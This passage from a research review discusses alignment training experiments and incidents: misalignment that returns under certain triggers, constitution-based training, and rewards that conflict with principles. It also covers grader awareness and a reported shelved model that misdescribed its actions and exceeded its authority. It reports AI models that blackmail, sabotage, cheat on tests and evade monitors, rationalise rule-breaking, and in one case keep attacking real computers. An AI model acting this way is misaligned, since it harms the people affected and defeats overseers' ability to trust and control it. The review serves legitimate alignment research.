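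Other ways of correcting a model can have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as Python text. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, in which safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent.

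Developers may be able to predict some of the triggers. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back if it puts the network in an internal state like the one the inoculation prompt produces. This similarity predicts the strength of a trigger better than the wording does. A made-up word is not a safe substitute for an ordinary inoculation prompt. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned such a word for situations in which bad behaviour was acceptable. Prompts containing the word increased misalignment, often even when they said that the situation did not apply.

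A conditionally misaligned model resembles the mixed agent, and the motive it acts on depends on the context. It has partly internalized what its developers want, since it behaves well in many situations it never trained on. But the developers can't safely assume that it will behave well everywhere, especially if they don't know which examples gave it the other motive.

### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

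Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several ways of training on such principles. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in invented situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

They first finetuned the model on about 10,000 examples of Claude resisting temptation in very similar situations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced examples in which Claude also explained its decision in terms of ethics and its own values, and training on the best of these reduced the rate to about 3%. Claude did the right thing in both sets, so most of the improvement came from how it explained its behaviour.

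Kutasov and colleagues got better results from even less similar examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice lowered the rate to about 1%, whereas the more similar examples had taken roughly 85 million tokens to do so. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, since the rate was 19% when they left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution.

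A comparison of released models supports the same conclusion. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on test-like situations. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is less informative than the experiments with Sonnet 4.

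Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. They suspect that when safety training hasn't covered a situation, a model relies on what it learned about AIs in pretraining. In one of their tests, Sonnet 4 was much more likely to misbehave when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

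Most of these experiments changed the text the model learned to imitate, so they did not keep the training signal exactly the same. They are still good evidence that developers can influence behaviour in new situations without rewarding the right action in each one. They don't establish that Claude has internalized the constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues recognise that a model may learn to recite the document without internalizing it.

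Jose and Stastny found an example of this problem. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when someone argued against it, and approved of its own cheats. Jose and Stastny hoped that this belief would work like an inoculation prompt. Instead, when the model later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a combined measure where higher is worse, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would get the four highest scores by chance once in 126 times.

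Documents can affect what a model learns later, though. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents saying that models that cheat prefer to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it judged actions that way more often when answering ethical questions. They suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than remove an old one, at least with the amount of training they used. Anthropic uses far more, so their result may not apply to Claude. But it is a good reason not to judge whether a model has internalized a principle by asking what it thinks of the principle.

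### When reward works against the principles

Training on principles may also fail if the reward later favours breaking them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with published weights, on a constitution that told it to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. This training used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were written as maths problems.

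A copy of gpt-oss-20b that had not learned the constitution gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps of it. Models that had learned the constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and caught up by step 120. Even when Khursheed and colleagues continued to reward following the constitution on other prompts, the rate reached 65%. A model trained without the rule against harm was slower by about the same amount, so that rule does not seem to explain the delay.

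The models still seemed to remember their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The same was true of 34% of the untreated model's harmful answers. Similar training on coding tasks taught both kinds of model to cheat. On one of the two sets of tests, monitors caught a smaller share of the cheats by the models with a constitution.

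But the constitution still had some influence where the new reward did not conflict with it. After learning to cheat at coding, the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the untreated model on unrelated writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases. After learning to answer harmful requests, they lied only slightly more than before, while the untreated model's lying increased.

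These results fit Mallen and Shlegeris's view that a reward for disobeying developers puts pressure on the motives the developers intended. They also suggest that good principles are not a substitute for fixing the reward. But the experiment used only one small model, and it was deliberately unfavourable to the constitution because half the prompts had the trigger and every coding task allowed cheating.

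Khursheed and colleagues found little benefit from giving reasons for the rules, which seems to contradict Kutasov and colleagues, but the two experiments compared different things. Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions that gave different reasons, or none, and one of the reasons was that the rules served American interests. Kutasov and colleagues compared example answers that explained good decisions with answers that only made them. Practice in reasoning about a value may help a model more than being told why a rule exists.

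Reward can also support the intended character. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same data for 95% of the computing power. For the other 5%, one model trained on ordinary reinforcement learning tasks and the other on conversations about health that rewarded beneficial behaviour. The second model did better across a set of more than 50 tests unlike its training. In a separate comparison, a model trained on beneficial behaviour in several domains was harder to steer with harmful prompts than a comparable model without that training. Because the reward changed, these results don't show what developers can achieve by other means, but they count against the idea that a model can learn only the narrow behaviour its grader checks.

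### Learning principles under a grader's eye

OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* teaches a model to reason about a written specification before it answers. In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues tested a version designed to prevent scheming. Khursheed and colleagues report that the effects of this version weakened only slightly after further reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities. They point out that such reinforcement learning may do little damage if it doesn't reward the opposite behaviour.

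The same work provided the preliminary evidence, cited by Højmark and colleagues, that alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. One reason to expect this is that if the model was honest in training because it thought someone was checking, the updates may strengthen its habit of checking for a grader, which would do little to keep it honest when there is no grader.

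Another possible, less worrying explanation for the finding is that artificial training tasks both make a model suspect a grader and teach lessons that don't carry over to realistic tasks. To test this, researchers would have to vary the model's awareness of being graded while keeping the tasks the same, perhaps by suppressing that awareness during training, as Anthropic did when testing Claude.

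Other results on similar training are mixed. Jose and Stastny describe research at OpenAI by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, who trained models on documents about aligned behaviour before the later stages of training. The models did better on tests that resembled the documents, but the improvement disappeared in more realistic settings or after training in reasoning.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

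In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking OpenAI's testers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did not quite meet the company's standard on these points.

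Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before completing a task. According to Jain, it is difficult to get a model to push through obstacles without exceeding its authority. Suppose an agent can finish a repair only by using a colleague's password. If the grader checks only whether the repair works, the agent gets full marks for taking the password and none for stopping to ask permission.

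An agent that pursues reward would take the password to earn the marks. An agent that likes finishing tasks might also take it, as might one that wants to help and wrongly assumes the user would approve. An inaccurate report could be an attempt to hide what the agent did, or a careless summary. The published accounts don't cover what OpenAI rewarded or what the model believed about its graders, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

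This evidence supports a modest version of the intent claim, because OpenAI wanted a model that stayed within its authority and did not reliably get one. It has almost no bearing on the loss claim. It is also a poor guide to how often training fails this way, since the public hears about a shelved model precisely because it did badly. OpenAI noticed the problem before release, but a model that did better on the same tests could have learned either to respect its limits or only to recognise the tests.

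Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards conflicting with a model's principles may be one cause of recent incidents in which models broke rules they knew. In one incident, a Claude model kept attacking real computers after arguing that they were simulated. Its argument resembles the excuses in their experiment, but that doesn't establish that conflicting rewards caused the incident.

OpenAI plans to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra got worse. It could train copies of the model to believe that graders penalise unauthorised work and see whether they stop doing such work. It could also repeat part of the training with the same rewards but clearer instructions about authority. If the copies given those instructions respected their limits on unfamiliar tasks, even when they believed that overstepping would earn more reward, that would be much better evidence about the model's goals than the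 decision to shelve it.
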